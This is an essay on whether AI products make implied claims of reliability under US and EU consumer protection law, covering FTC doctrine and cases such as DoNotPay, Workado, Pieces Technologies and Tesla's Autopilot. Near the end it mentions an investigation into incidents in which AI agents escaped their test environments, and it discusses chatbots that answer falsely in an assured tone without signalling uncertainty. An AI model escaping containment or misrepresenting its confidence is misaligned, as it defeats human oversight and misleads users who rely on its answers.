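# Implied Claims of Competence in AI Products under Consumer Protection Law

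## How the law finds a claim that nobody stated

Consumer protection law in the United States and the European Union forbids companies from misleading people who buy or use their products. The main American rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce." The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and the states have similar statutes. The EU counterpart is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD). Both laws cover implied claims, which are factual messages that reasonable consumers take from a seller's words, design or conduct even though the seller never states them. AI chatbots answer nearly everything in the same fluent, assured style, whether or not the answer is right, and no settled rule determines whether that style amounts to an implied claim of reliability.

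A salaried employee in the United States who works from home might ask a chatbot whether the spare room is deductible on a federal tax return. The chatbot might answer yes in three tidy paragraphs, giving a rate of five dollars a square foot, up to 300 square feet, and directions for entering the deduction. That rule exists, but it is for the self-employed, and federal law gives an ordinary employee no such deduction. An employee who files the return on this advice would later owe the tax, with interest. This error is a hallucination, a false or invented statement that an AI model presents as fact. The term includes real rules applied to the wrong person.

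The employee might have taken any of four claims from that reply. They need keeping apart, because different evidence would show each one false.

- (a) This answer is true. The tax code settles that.
- (b) The product is usually right. Only an error rate over many questions can settle that.
- (c) The product would say if it did not know. To check, someone has to feed it questions it cannot answer and count how often it declines or hedges.
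- (d) The company built it to aim at the best answer. The evidence for that sits in training goals and design documents.

Some of the four claims can be true while others are false. If a chatbot is right 95 times in 100, (b) is true, but (a) is false for the five people who get wrong answers. If a company sincerely aims at the best answer but ships a product that never replies "I don't know", (d) is true and (c) is false. The reply about the spare room nearly states (a). Nobody stated the other three, so a regulator who wants to rely on them has to show that consumers infer them.

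### Deception under Section 5

The working definition of deception comes from the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter the FTC (1983) sent to Congress. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or how they behave toward the product. The agency does not have to identify an actual victim.

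The reasonable consumer has ordinary good sense but no special expertise. A seller is not liable for every outlandish reading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, the stock example from a 1963 case. But a practice need only mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and if an advertisement has two reasonable meanings, the seller is liable for the false one. If the seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the agency asks how an ordinary member of that group would react. Sellers are generally not liable for puffery, which is praise too vague or exaggerated for reasonable consumers to rely on as fact.

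Materiality would probably be easy to establish in a case about chatbot accuracy. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are implied claims that the seller intended. It applies the same presumption to claims about health, safety and the central characteristics of a product, including how well it performs. Accuracy is arguably the most central characteristic of a question-answering product. The agency promised to take "special caution" with implied claims outside those categories.

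Another passage in the same letter favors the companies. When a product is cheap, frequently bought and easy for customers to judge, the agency will examine the practice closely before bringing a case, since sellers who depend on repeat customers have little reason to lie. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, pointed out that many AI services are inexpensive, constantly used and publicly benchmarked. This argument applies to the product as a whole but much less to a single answer, as Sayyed partly concedes. The employee who asked about the spare room could not easily judge the answer, having asked because they did not know.

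### When an agency may trust its own reading

The words of an express claim establish its meaning, but to find an implied claim, the FTC looks at the net impression, which is the overall message a consumer takes away, fine print included. It examines "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately," a phrase it borrowed from a 1963 appeals court ruling.

The Commission described its procedure in *Thompson Medical*, a 1984 decision about the pain-relief cream Aspercreme. The commissioners first view the advertisement themselves. If they cannot tell with confidence what it conveys, they turn to extrinsic evidence: consumer surveys, testimony, expert opinion, or copy tests, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask them about its message. They give the most weight to a survey of what consumers thought when they saw that advertisement.

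Kraft, the food company, challenged this procedure after losing a case about its cheese advertising. In the mid-1980s it told television viewers that a Kraft Singles slice "has five ounces" of milk, "so her little bones get calcium they need to grow." Each slice was made from five ounces of milk, but processing removes about 30 percent of the calcium, and most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Kraft's. The FTC found two claims that the script never stated: that a slice has the calcium of five ounces of milk, and that it has more calcium than most imitation slices. The commissioners inferred the first claim from details such as the word "has," the word "so" joining the milk to the calcium, and a picture of milk rising to a five-ounce mark on a glass. They relied on their own viewing of the commercials, although they noted that the survey evidence was consistent with their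 reading.

In *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), Kraft argued that a handful of commissioners could not know how the public understands an advertisement, and that the Commission should be required to have a survey whenever the alleged claim is implied. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument and held that the Commission may rely on its own reasoned analysis so long as the claims are "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement." The court reasoned that implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible, and that the Commission may not go looking for claims at the barely discernible end.

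The Commission had, however, declined to find the claim about imitation slices in a companion advertisement, because that advertisement made no comparison and the surveys did not support the reading. Although the Seventh Circuit ruled for the Commission, it conceded that there was a compelling policy argument for normally requiring extrinsic evidence. Businesses that sue each other for false advertising under the Lanham Act, another federal statute, generally already need such evidence when the claim is implied.

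*ECM BioFilms* shows how the Commission can use a survey to identify an implied claim when a word has no obvious meaning. ECM sold an additive that it claimed made plastic biodegrade faster. The word "biodegradable" on a bottle doesn't specify how soon the bottle will decompose, so the Commission used a survey to find out what consumers expected. According to Waste360, a waste-industry publication, 13 percent of respondents thought an unlabeled plastic bottle would fully decompose within five years, compared with at least 44 to 49 percent when the bottle had the label. For a plastic bag, the figure rose from 21 to 41 percent. The Commission concluded that the label misled a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and the Sixth Circuit let the Commission's order stand in *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2017).

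The unlabeled bottle matters in that design because some people believe odd things about plastic without seeing a label, and the seller should not be held responsible for those beliefs. ECM was responsible for the difference, which was at least 31 percentage points for the bottle and 20 for the bag. To show that a chatbot's assured tone carries a claim, a regulator would need a similar comparison, with the same answer in a less assured tone as the control.

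The four claims would fall at different points on the Kraft continuum. Claim (a) is explicit in an answer that gives a rate per square foot, so no survey is needed to find its meaning, though a company may well contest whether the software's statement is the company's own. Claim (b), that the product is usually right, is a natural inference from a long run of confident answers, but a commissioner reading one transcript cannot tell how many users draw it. Claims (c) and (d) concern how the product works internally, and they look more like the "biodegradable" claim because they may or may not be widely believed. Sayyed raised this objection to a policy that the FTC proposed in July 2026, which relies on a version of (d), and argued that the agency needs evidence for each company.

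### A claim without words

Older law supports treating the way an AI product answers as a claim. In its 1964 rule on cigarettes, the Commission reasoned that a product's "nature, appearance, or intended use" can create an impression, and that a seller who leaves a false impression uncorrected is responsible for the deception.

In *Peacock Buick*, a 1975 decision that the FTC cites in its deception statement, a dealer sold late-model used cars without disclosing their history. The Commission held that deception can arise from "the setting in which a sale is made and the expectations of the buyer." When a nearly new car sells at close to list price, some buyers will assume, unless told otherwise, that nobody has used it in a way that substantially reduces its value. If the car has a history that buyers disfavor, that assumption is false, and the dealer's silence leaves it uncorrected. A dealer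 can therefore deceive buyers without saying anything false about the car. An appeals court affirmed the decision in 1977.

The price in that case implied a claim about condition because price usually goes with condition, and buyers reasonably infer one from the other. Listeners similarly infer knowledge from fluency, because a person who can give the rate, the cap and the right line of the tax form normally knows the subject. A chatbot can give the same kind of specific answer without that knowledge. A half-empty box can likewise suggest a quantity it doesn't hold. In another case, the agency's judge thought that an ordinary person expects the size of a package to bear some relation to the quantity inside.

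*Leonard Porter* (1976) shows the limit of inferring a claim from the product alone. The agency's lawyers alleged that buyers in Alaska took unmarked craft items for the handmade work of Alaska natives. The Commission examined the items, could not tell from them what buyers assumed, and dismissed the complaint for lack of evidence. It added that the proof need not be elaborate, but there had to be some. People already know what a high price on a used car suggests, but fluent machine-written text is much newer, so a regulator who didn't survey buyers would run a real risk of losing for the same reason.

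According to the FTC, offering any product for sale also implies that it is fit for its purpose, and failing to disclose that it is unfit is a deceptive omission. This would support something like claim (b) without relying on the chatbot's tone or fluency. But it is hard to say what a general-purpose chatbot is for. A high error rate on tax questions makes it unfit if its purpose is to answer them, but may be tolerable if its purpose is to produce drafts for a person to check. The seller's own marketing will often determine which description is fair.

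### Evidence and fine print

A seller who implies a factual claim must be able to support it. Since *Pfizer*, a 1972 decision about a sunburn remedy called Un-Burn, the FTC has expected sellers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, which lawyers call substantiation. This doctrine was later based on an implied claim itself. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2011), the Commission held in 1977 that anyone who makes a product claim also represents that the claim is more than "mere surmise or wishful thinking."

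How much evidence a seller needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting proof, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A seller who mentions a level of support, with a phrase like "studies show," must have at least that much. In *POM Wonderful* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the Commission's finding against a pomegranate juice company that had advertised its products as treating or preventing disease. The company had studies, but they did not adequately support those claims.

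This shifts the burden to the AI company. If a regulator establishes that consumers hear claim (b), that the product is usually right, the regulator doesn't need to prove the chatbot unreliable. The company has to show that, when it made the claim, it had good evidence that the chatbot was reliable on the kinds of question consumers ask. A high score on a mathematics benchmark would be weak evidence that it answers questions about home-office deductions correctly.

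A company usually cannot avoid an implied claim by adding a line of small type if the rest of the product contradicts that line. The FTC observes that many reasonable people do not read an entire advertisement, so accurate text may not cure a false headline, and pro forma disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message. In a case about the mouthwash Listerine, the Commission gave no credit for a formal statement that the product was not an absolute preventive, because promises of fewer colds followed it. Kraft added a subscript giving the true calcium figure, 70 percent, but the administrative judge found it confusing and inconspicuous.

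Fine print or body text is occasionally enough to qualify or correct a headline. In a case against Litton, an appliance maker, the Commission accepted fine print in one advertisement for a qualification of limited relevance, but rejected it for a qualification that changed what the headline meant. In a case about a prize contest, it held that the body text corrected a doubtful headline because nobody could enter without reading the text. A correction must reach consumers before they decide and be strong enough to displace the impression. Consumers are unlikely to see a warning on a terms-of-service page in time. They are more likely to see a standing line under the chat window, but it is so general that it may do little to change the impression left by a specific answer.

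### Unfairness, which needs no claim

Section 5 also bans unfair practices, and the FTC can find a practice unfair without considering what consumers believed the company was telling them. The FTC (1980) set out the test in another letter to Congress. The injury must be substantial, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. The FTC wrote the letter in response to complaints that it had been using unfairness to enforce its own view of public policy. According to the FTC, Congress wrote the same principles into the statute in 1994.

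The employee's tax bill fits the first part well enough, since substantial injury usually means money, and a small loss spread over many people qualifies. Whether the employee could reasonably have avoided the loss is more contestable. The employee could have asked an accountant, but the FTC recognized that hiring independent experts to check a product may cost more than individual consumers can sensibly spend. The company would reply that checking a government web page is free.

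The weighing of benefits would probably decide such a case. Millions of people get free or cheap help from chatbots, much of it right, and a rule that made chatbots answer less readily would take some of that help away. In a similar example from the FTC, a seller who omits complex technical data may make it harder for buyers to choose, but may also be able to charge them less. The agency's rule on home insulation supports the other side. Buyers had no common measure for comparing products, so the agency required sellers to test insulation by a set method and advertise the resulting figure, the R-value. It justified the general requirement as a cure for unfairness, so it did not need to find that each seller had misled anyone. An accuracy figure for chatbots would be the same type of requirement, if people could agree on how to measure accuracy.

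### The European directive

Article 5 of the UCPD sets out a general ban on unfair commercial practices. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence, roughly the skill and care that people may reasonably expect from an honest trader in that field, and if it materially distorts the average consumer's economic behavior or is likely to. Articles 6 and 7 cover one common kind of unfair practice, misleading practices, and Articles 8 and 9 cover another, aggressive practices, which work by harassment, coercion or undue influence. An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. A chatbot that only gives wrong answers does not coerce anyone, so the rules on misleading practices are the relevant ones here.

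Article 6 of the directive, on misleading actions, covers false information and also correct information whose overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer. The information can concern a product's risks, its fitness for purpose or the results to expect from it, among other subjects. The focus on overall presentation resembles the net impression test in American law. The directive's preamble also partly resembles the American substantiation requirement, since it calls for courts and agencies to have the power to make traders produce evidence for their factual claims.

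The two systems treat omissions differently. The FTC considers an omission deceptive when it leaves a claim, practice or reasonable expectation misleading, so it must first find a false impression. It has said that not every omission qualifies, "even if providing the information would benefit consumers." Under Article 7, a trader misleads by omitting material information that the average consumer needs, in context, for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to lead to a transactional decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. Hiding the information, or giving it unclearly or too late, also counts as an omission. A European regulator might therefore argue that a subscriber needs to know a chatbot's error rate on tax questions, without addressing what its fluent tone implied. The regulator would still have to show that the information is material, and Article 7 makes allowance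 for the limits of the medium.

The average consumer in these provisions is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, which sounds like someone who would double-check a chatbot's answers. A case about the Italian lender Compass Banca raised the question of whether such a person can also have ordinary human weaknesses. The bank offered loan customers an optional insurance policy, unrelated to the loan, to sign at the same time. The Italian competition authority thought that customers saw the two as a single package, and in 2019 it fined the bank 4.7 million euros for an aggressive practice. On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the European Union's highest court whether the legal standard should take account of research on bounded rationality, meaning that people decide with limited attention and predictable biases.

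In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union kept the existing definition of the average consumer but interpreted it less strictly. "Well-informed" refers to what a trader may presume all consumers know, not to facts about the particular transaction. An attentive person can still be subject to cognitive bias, but the mere risk of bias is not enough. Someone must show that, in the specific situation, the practice would substantially alter the behavior of a reasonably attentive person. The court also did not treat the joint offer as aggressive in all circumstances. *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) calls the ruling a cautious update with a rather high threshold and expects national courts to diverge in applying it.

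The ruling helps both sides in chatbot cases. A company can argue that everyone now knows AI makes mistakes, and a court might well count that as general knowledge. But under the definition, consumers are not presumed to know how often a particular product errs on a particular kind of question. A tendency to trust fluent text could also count as a bias if someone proves its effect, though it is unsettled what form the proof should take. According to the directive's preamble, the average consumer test is not a statistical one, and national courts must exercise their own judgment. A European judge may therefore not need a consumer survey, though an American agency would be wise to commission one.

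EU and US law also differ on free services, though less than it first appears. The UCPD applies to practices connected with the "promotion, sale or supply" of a product, and supply does not require a price. The European Commission's 2021 guidance treats a decision to continue using an online service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision, so the UCPD can cover a company that misleads people into staying with a free chatbot. Section 5 has no payment requirement either, and the FTC treats any effect on consumers' conduct toward a product as material. In the US, free services are more of a problem for unfairness claims, where the typical injury is a loss of money.

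The employee's own decision to file the return fits the European scheme badly. The directive defines a transactional decision as one about buying, paying for, keeping or disposing of a product, or exercising a contractual right over it, and filing a tax return is none of those. The American test may be wider here. The FTC cites a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, where the harm came from what owners did with the product after buying it.

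## DoNotPay, Workado and Pieces: cases over stated AI performance

Some AI companies state how good their products are, and American regulators have brought several cases over those statements. Such cases are easier to prove than one about a chatbot's tone, because a regulator can compare the seller's words or numbers with the product. In September 2024 the FTC announced actions against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith, FTC staff saw three of them as familiar cases about deceptive business opportunities. The other two concerned DoNotPay, which sold legal help, and Rytr, which sold a writing tool. Only the DoNotPay case was about how well an AI product worked. The FTC has since brought similar cases over weapons scanners, face recognition, a tool for making websites accessible to disabled people, and a detector of AI-written text. With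 DoNotPay, that makes at least five cases about AI performance, and all five ended in settlements.

### DoNotPay

DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months for what it called "the world's first robot lawyer." Subscribers described a problem to a chatbot and received a demand letter, a contract or papers for small claims court. The FTC's January 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, reproduces advertising that promised "ironclad" demand letters and "perfectly valid legal documents" and warned people off "iffy" templates, saying that legal matters require proper knowledge. The company's website also displayed a quotation, credited to the Los Angeles Times, that the robot's work was astonishingly similar to what human lawyers do, but it came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where young people post their own writing.

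According to the FTC, when an assault victim used the "Sue Now" feature, the chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident. It then invited further questions or concerns, but whatever the subscriber typed, it replied with a note about updating personal details in the settings menu. The feature produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a court judgment could be costly.

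DoNotPay expressly called its service a "robot lawyer," but it largely implied what that meant in practice. The FTC read the phrase to mean that the service applied the relevant law to each customer's facts, used legal expertise to avoid problems such as missed filing deadlines, and detected legal violations on customers' websites. Parts of that reading were nearly explicit in the company's own text. One page told assault victims that it is usually easier to have DoNotPay's "expertise" on their side. The FTC cited no consumer survey. It alleged that the company made the claim "expressly or by implication," a standard phrase that meant the agency did not have to separate what was stated from what was implied.

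The FTC challenged the lawyer claim mostly on the ground that DoNotPay had not tested it. The company had not checked whether its legal features performed like a human lawyer. Its employees had not tested the accuracy of most of the documents and advice, and it had not hired attorneys to do so. The service combined chatbot software with a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, and nobody had trained any part of it on a comprehensive, current body of American law. Some subscribers had complained that documents were unfit for use. The FTC did not give an error rate or compare the letters with ones written by lawyers, and the substantiation rule did not require it to do so.

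DoNotPay also made two simpler claims. It advertised that it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, which it could not do. It also advertised features that the basic subscription did not include. In letters to people who commented on the settlement, the FTC called these two claims false or misleading and the lawyer claim unsubstantiated.

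DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to email people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement. The FTC's 20-year order bars the company from claiming that a product works like a human lawyer or any other professional unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The order's definition of professional services includes accounting, medicine, psychology and teaching. DoNotPay would therefore need such evidence before claiming that a chatbot could handle tax returns as an accountant would.

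### Workado

Workado sold a detector that estimated whether a person or an AI system had written a text. Its customers included marketers who drafted copy with AI and wanted to know which sentences sounded robotic. Workado advertised 98.3 percent accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and other systems. It also told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

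According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), Workado took a free model from the internet. Students in Norway had built it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published test results for several kinds of writing. Workado used the published result for academic text and did no testing of its own. A detector of this type learns whatever separates the two sets of examples it is trained on, so the features that distinguish a machine-written abstract may be missing from a machine-written advertisement.

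In the students' other results, the model's best overall accuracy was 74.5 percent on a mix of human and AI-written text from outside academia. It recognized only 53.2 percent of the AI-written non-academic text. In its press release, the FTC called 53 percent the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, which confuses the detection rate for AI-written text with overall accuracy. Overall accuracy also counts the human-written texts that the model classifies correctly. If half of the test texts were AI-written and both figures came from the same test, the model must have classified about 96 percent of the human-written texts correctly.

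The FTC's comparison with a coin toss was therefore fair for a marketer who submits only AI-written copy and wants to know whether a detector would catch it. A teacher would care more about false accusations against students, and on that measure the same model may have done far better than chance. Workado's claim of 98 percent accuracy is unsupported for either use, but buyers can learn little from any single accuracy figure unless they know what was in the test.

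Workado expressly stated its performance figure and listed the AI systems it supposedly covered. The most important claim, that the figure held for the kind of writing customers would submit, was partly implied. The FTC could use the developers' public results to show that this claim was wrong, without running an experiment.

The final order of August 2025 required no payment. The FTC prohibited Workado from making any claim about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time of each claim. The company must also keep its test data, along with any documents on why that data suits customers' expected use of the product. That last requirement addresses the mismatch between abstracts and marketing copy. Workado also had to email its subscribers.

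The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), a Federal Register notice published in May 2025, described a stricter order that would have required Workado to post a statement of its supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, although one of its definitions still refers to a provision on public statements. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to make Workado disclose its detector's efficacy on its website. That group and the Electronic Privacy Information Center both asked for independent testing, and the latter also asked the FTC to find Workado's conduct unfair. The FTC declined all these requests, replying that a ban on unsupported claims already gave consumers substantial protection.

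### Pieces Technologies

The Texas Attorney General's case against Pieces Technologies concerned the company's claims about hallucinations. Pieces, based in Dallas, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000." In September 2024 the Attorney General's office announced a settlement, having concluded that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

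The attorney general worded the announcement cautiously and did not give a corrected rate. A severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 is hard to verify. If the rate is measured per summary, a tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was that low. Someone with medical training would have to compare each summary with the patient's record.

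In a statement published in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. The company objected that the agreement did not mention safety and dealt only with how Pieces reported hallucination rates on a severity-based scale. It added that no industry-wide scale existed for hallucinations in hospital summaries.

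The lack of a common scale for severity helps Pieces less than the company suggested. A summary might invent a childhood case of asthma or a dose of blood thinner, and the seller defines which of these counts as severe. Pieces stated the rate expressly, but a hospital would also infer that "severe" meant roughly what its own doctors mean by it, and that Pieces had measured the rate in conditions like the hospital's. A rate could be arithmetically correct and still mislead on either point. It is unclear from the public accounts which problem, if either, Texas had found.

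Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure that hospital staff know how far to rely on them. The agreement imposes no financial penalty and lasts five years, though according to Pieces the attorney general can end it after one year on request. Of the three settlements, only this one covers how far users should rely on the output as well as what the seller advertises.

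### Evolv and IntelliVision

Evolv Technologies and IntelliVision settled with the FTC in late 2024 over broader promises. Evolv sold AI weapons scanners to schools and other customers, advertising that they would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student, while flagging items such as laptops. Evolv agreed to let certain schools cancel their contracts. IntelliVision advertised its face recognition software as free of gender and racial bias and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the training images came from about 100,000 people, and the company lacked evidence for its claim about bias. The claims in both cases were largely express. The FTC filed the Evolv case in federal court after the parties had settled, so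 they asked the judge to approve their agreement and there was no trial.

### How much a consent order decides

DoNotPay and Workado both signed consent orders, which are settlements that the FTC issues as binding orders, without admitting or denying the allegations. Neither the FTC nor a court formally decided that either company had deceived anyone. The FTC stated only that it had "reason to believe" each company had broken the law. The "Findings" section of the DoNotPay order only identifies the company and its London address and confirms that the FTC has jurisdiction.

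A consent order binds the company that signs it. DoNotPay had promised the State Bar of California in January 2022 that it would stop calling its service the world's first robot lawyer, but it continued to do so. Under the order, a similar lapse could now bring civil penalties. Techdirt, a technology news site, observed that companies often get into serious trouble with the FTC when they break an order that had looked mild.

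These consent orders have a much weaker effect on other companies. The FTC can seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly does what the Commission has already ruled deceptive in a case against someone else, but the FTC Act excludes consent orders from that power. In a 1961 antitrust case involving the chemical company du Pont, the Supreme Court also gave negotiated decrees little persuasive value in later litigation. If the FTC sued another AI company, that company could still contest every point that DoNotPay and Workado conceded to settle, including what the advertising meant and how much testing the law requires.

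Settlements still influence companies that want to avoid similar cases against them. Crowell & Moring told clients in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims was still developing but would probably involve information about a model's training and testing. This advice concerns what the FTC is likely to require, and a court might require less.

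### Rytr and the limits of blaming the tool

The Rytr case shows how quickly a later Commission can undo a consent order. Rytr's writing tool could generate customer reviews from very little input. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of them. The FTC claimed that Rytr had given others the means to deceive consumers, and that it was unfair to offer a service that could generate reviews without regard for accuracy. It did not accuse Rytr of exaggerating what the tool could do. A December 2024 order barred Rytr from offering any review-writing service. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

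A year later, with Ferguson as chair, the FTC vacated the order. The White House's AI Action Plan had directed the agency to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, but the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also rejected the case on its legal merits. A company can violate Section 5 by supplying others with the means to deceive if it hands out deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or should know that its customer will break the law. The Commission found that the complaint supported none of these grounds. An honest customer could use the tool to draft a genuine review, and the FTC had not alleged that anyone published a false one. Ferguson had warned in his dissent that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and word processors.

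The unfairness charge also failed for lack of facts. The original complaint had not shown that the tool injured consumers or was likely to, and it had dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence. This reasoning could make it harder for a regulator to treat hallucinations as an unfair practice. A list of possible chatbot errors would probably not be enough. The regulator would need evidence that people lost money and a fair account of how the chatbot helped other users.

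The deception part of the decision is less useful to chatbot companies. A fake review would deceive strangers reading it on a shopping site, while Rytr's customer knew where the text came from. The employee who asked a chatbot about the spare room, however, was the product's user and was misled by the answer itself. The Commission also wrote that companies that deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI "should be held accountable," and cited DoNotPay as an example. It has therefore kept the DoNotPay approach after a change of administration but abandoned the Rytr approach.

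The agency has continued to bring cases over false descriptions of AI products. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which together agreed to pay $930,000. They had sold small businesses an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to target advertisements based on conversations picked up by smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service relied on resold email lists, according to the law firm Wiley's newsletter, *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (September 15, 2026)*. The case concerned whether the advertised capability existed, so it adds little about how accurate a working product must be. The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR that emerged in late September also adds little on that question. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC* (2026), reported that it focuses on safety controls for AI agents, the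 handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents escaped their test environments.

### Products that state no accuracy figure

The Workado order restricts what the company may claim about accuracy, but Workado can comply by never mentioning accuracy again. The FTC declined a request to make it publish an accuracy figure. This gives companies a reason to avoid measuring or advertising accuracy. Texas investigated Pieces after it measured its product's hallucinations and advertised the result, and a rival that had measured nothing would have given the state much less to investigate.

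Workado is still relevant to companies that publish benchmark scores, because its 98.3 percent figure came from a real test on the wrong kind of text. A chatbot maker that advertises a science benchmark score to the general public could face the same objection.

DoNotPay is the most relevant of these cases to products marketed without an accuracy figure. The FTC treated the job title in "robot lawyer" as a claim about performance and asked for tests comparing the product with human lawyers. It would presumably do the same to a company that marketed its chatbot as a tax expert. If the chatbot in the spare-room example had no such marketing, a regulator would have to find claim (b), that the product is usually right, in the answers themselves. The FTC did not attempt this in any of its five performance cases.

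The cases are even less informative about claim (c), that the product would indicate when it could not answer. DoNotPay's chatbot gave a stock reply to questions it could not handle and produced a letter anyway. The FTC used those facts to argue that the service did not work like a lawyer, but it did not allege that consumers expected the chatbot to indicate when it could not help.

DoNotPay could also have argued that nobody takes a phrase like "robot lawyer" literally. Because the company settled, no judge had to decide whether the phrase was a factual claim or puffery.

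## Tesla's Autopilot and the limits of the puffery defence

Unlike DoNotPay, Tesla argued before a judge over the meaning of its product names. It has used the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving since 2016. Autopilot accelerates, brakes and keeps the car in its lane on highways, as Roy and Kirkham (2025) explain in *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold*. Full Self-Driving also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals on city streets. In the cars people buy, both require the driver to keep watching the road. Tesla told buyers this, so the disputes test how the law treats suggestive names accompanied by warnings that contradict them.

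### California's case over the two names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, began investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021. It objected to the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and to a sentence on Tesla's website claiming that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat." The DMV filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses, and an administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025. In such cases the judge proposes a decision, which the DMV can adopt or change.

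Electrek, a news site harshly critical of Tesla's marketing, reports in *FSD false advertising case* that the judge found the name "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual." Tesla had argued that "no reasonable person" would believe the name meant that the car fully drives itself. This is close to a puffery defense, but an awkward one, because that is the plain meaning of the name. Tesla also described a sentence on its website as a statement of future intent, but the judge noted that the company had written it in the present tense.

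"Autopilot" was a harder case. Tesla has long maintained that the name refers to aircraft systems that do most of the flying while a pilot stays in charge. The judge agreed that the name was not unambiguously false but still found it misleading, because a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot doesn't need the driver's constant attention. According to the ruling, Tesla was following "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead people while keeping some deniability.

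By that reasoning, a vague phrase such as "a joy to drive" supports a puffery defense because it has no particular factual meaning. An ambiguous phrase does not help the seller, because it has at least two factual meanings, and if reasonable buyers adopt the false one, the seller has misled them. "Autopilot" could mean a system that a driver supervises or one that a driver can leave alone, and only the first describes Tesla's product.

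The judge also considered surveys of people who had seen the marketing. Tesla's own polling expert found that roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Under the FTC's approach, a third would probably count as a significant minority. But some of the "partly confused" buyers may have had much milder misunderstandings than believing that nobody needs to watch the road.

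The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending both licenses for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer license. In February 2026 the department confirmed that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing and would keep selling cars without interruption (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

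Tesla had meanwhile sued to overturn the ruling. In its complaint, dated 13 February, Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that the names confused consumers about whether the cars could safely drive without a human at the wheel, and that the department had known about the names for years. Tesla had raised the latter point in 2023, along with a free-speech defense, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). A court could still decide that the DMV needed better evidence of what buyers believed.

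Tesla said it had told buyers they "cannot fully rely" on either system, according to Business Insider's *A California judge rules that Tesla misled consumers*. The DMV had argued from the start that a disclaimer does not cure a product name it contradicts, and the judge's findings strongly suggest that Tesla's warnings were not enough. But the DMV did accept a warning in the name itself. After Tesla adopted the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)," the department narrowed its focus to "Autopilot." The added word repeats what Tesla had been saying elsewhere, but buyers see it whenever they read the name.

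### Buyers and investors

Tesla's customers have had less success so far. In early 2017 Thomas LoSavio paid $8,000 for two software packages on a new Model S, including Full Self-Driving, and later sued. He challenged the feature names themselves, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Stay ADvised* (2024). But in May 2024 a federal court in California allowed the false-advertising claims to proceed only where they rested on two more specific statements. Tesla had said its cars contained the hardware needed for full self-driving, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country.

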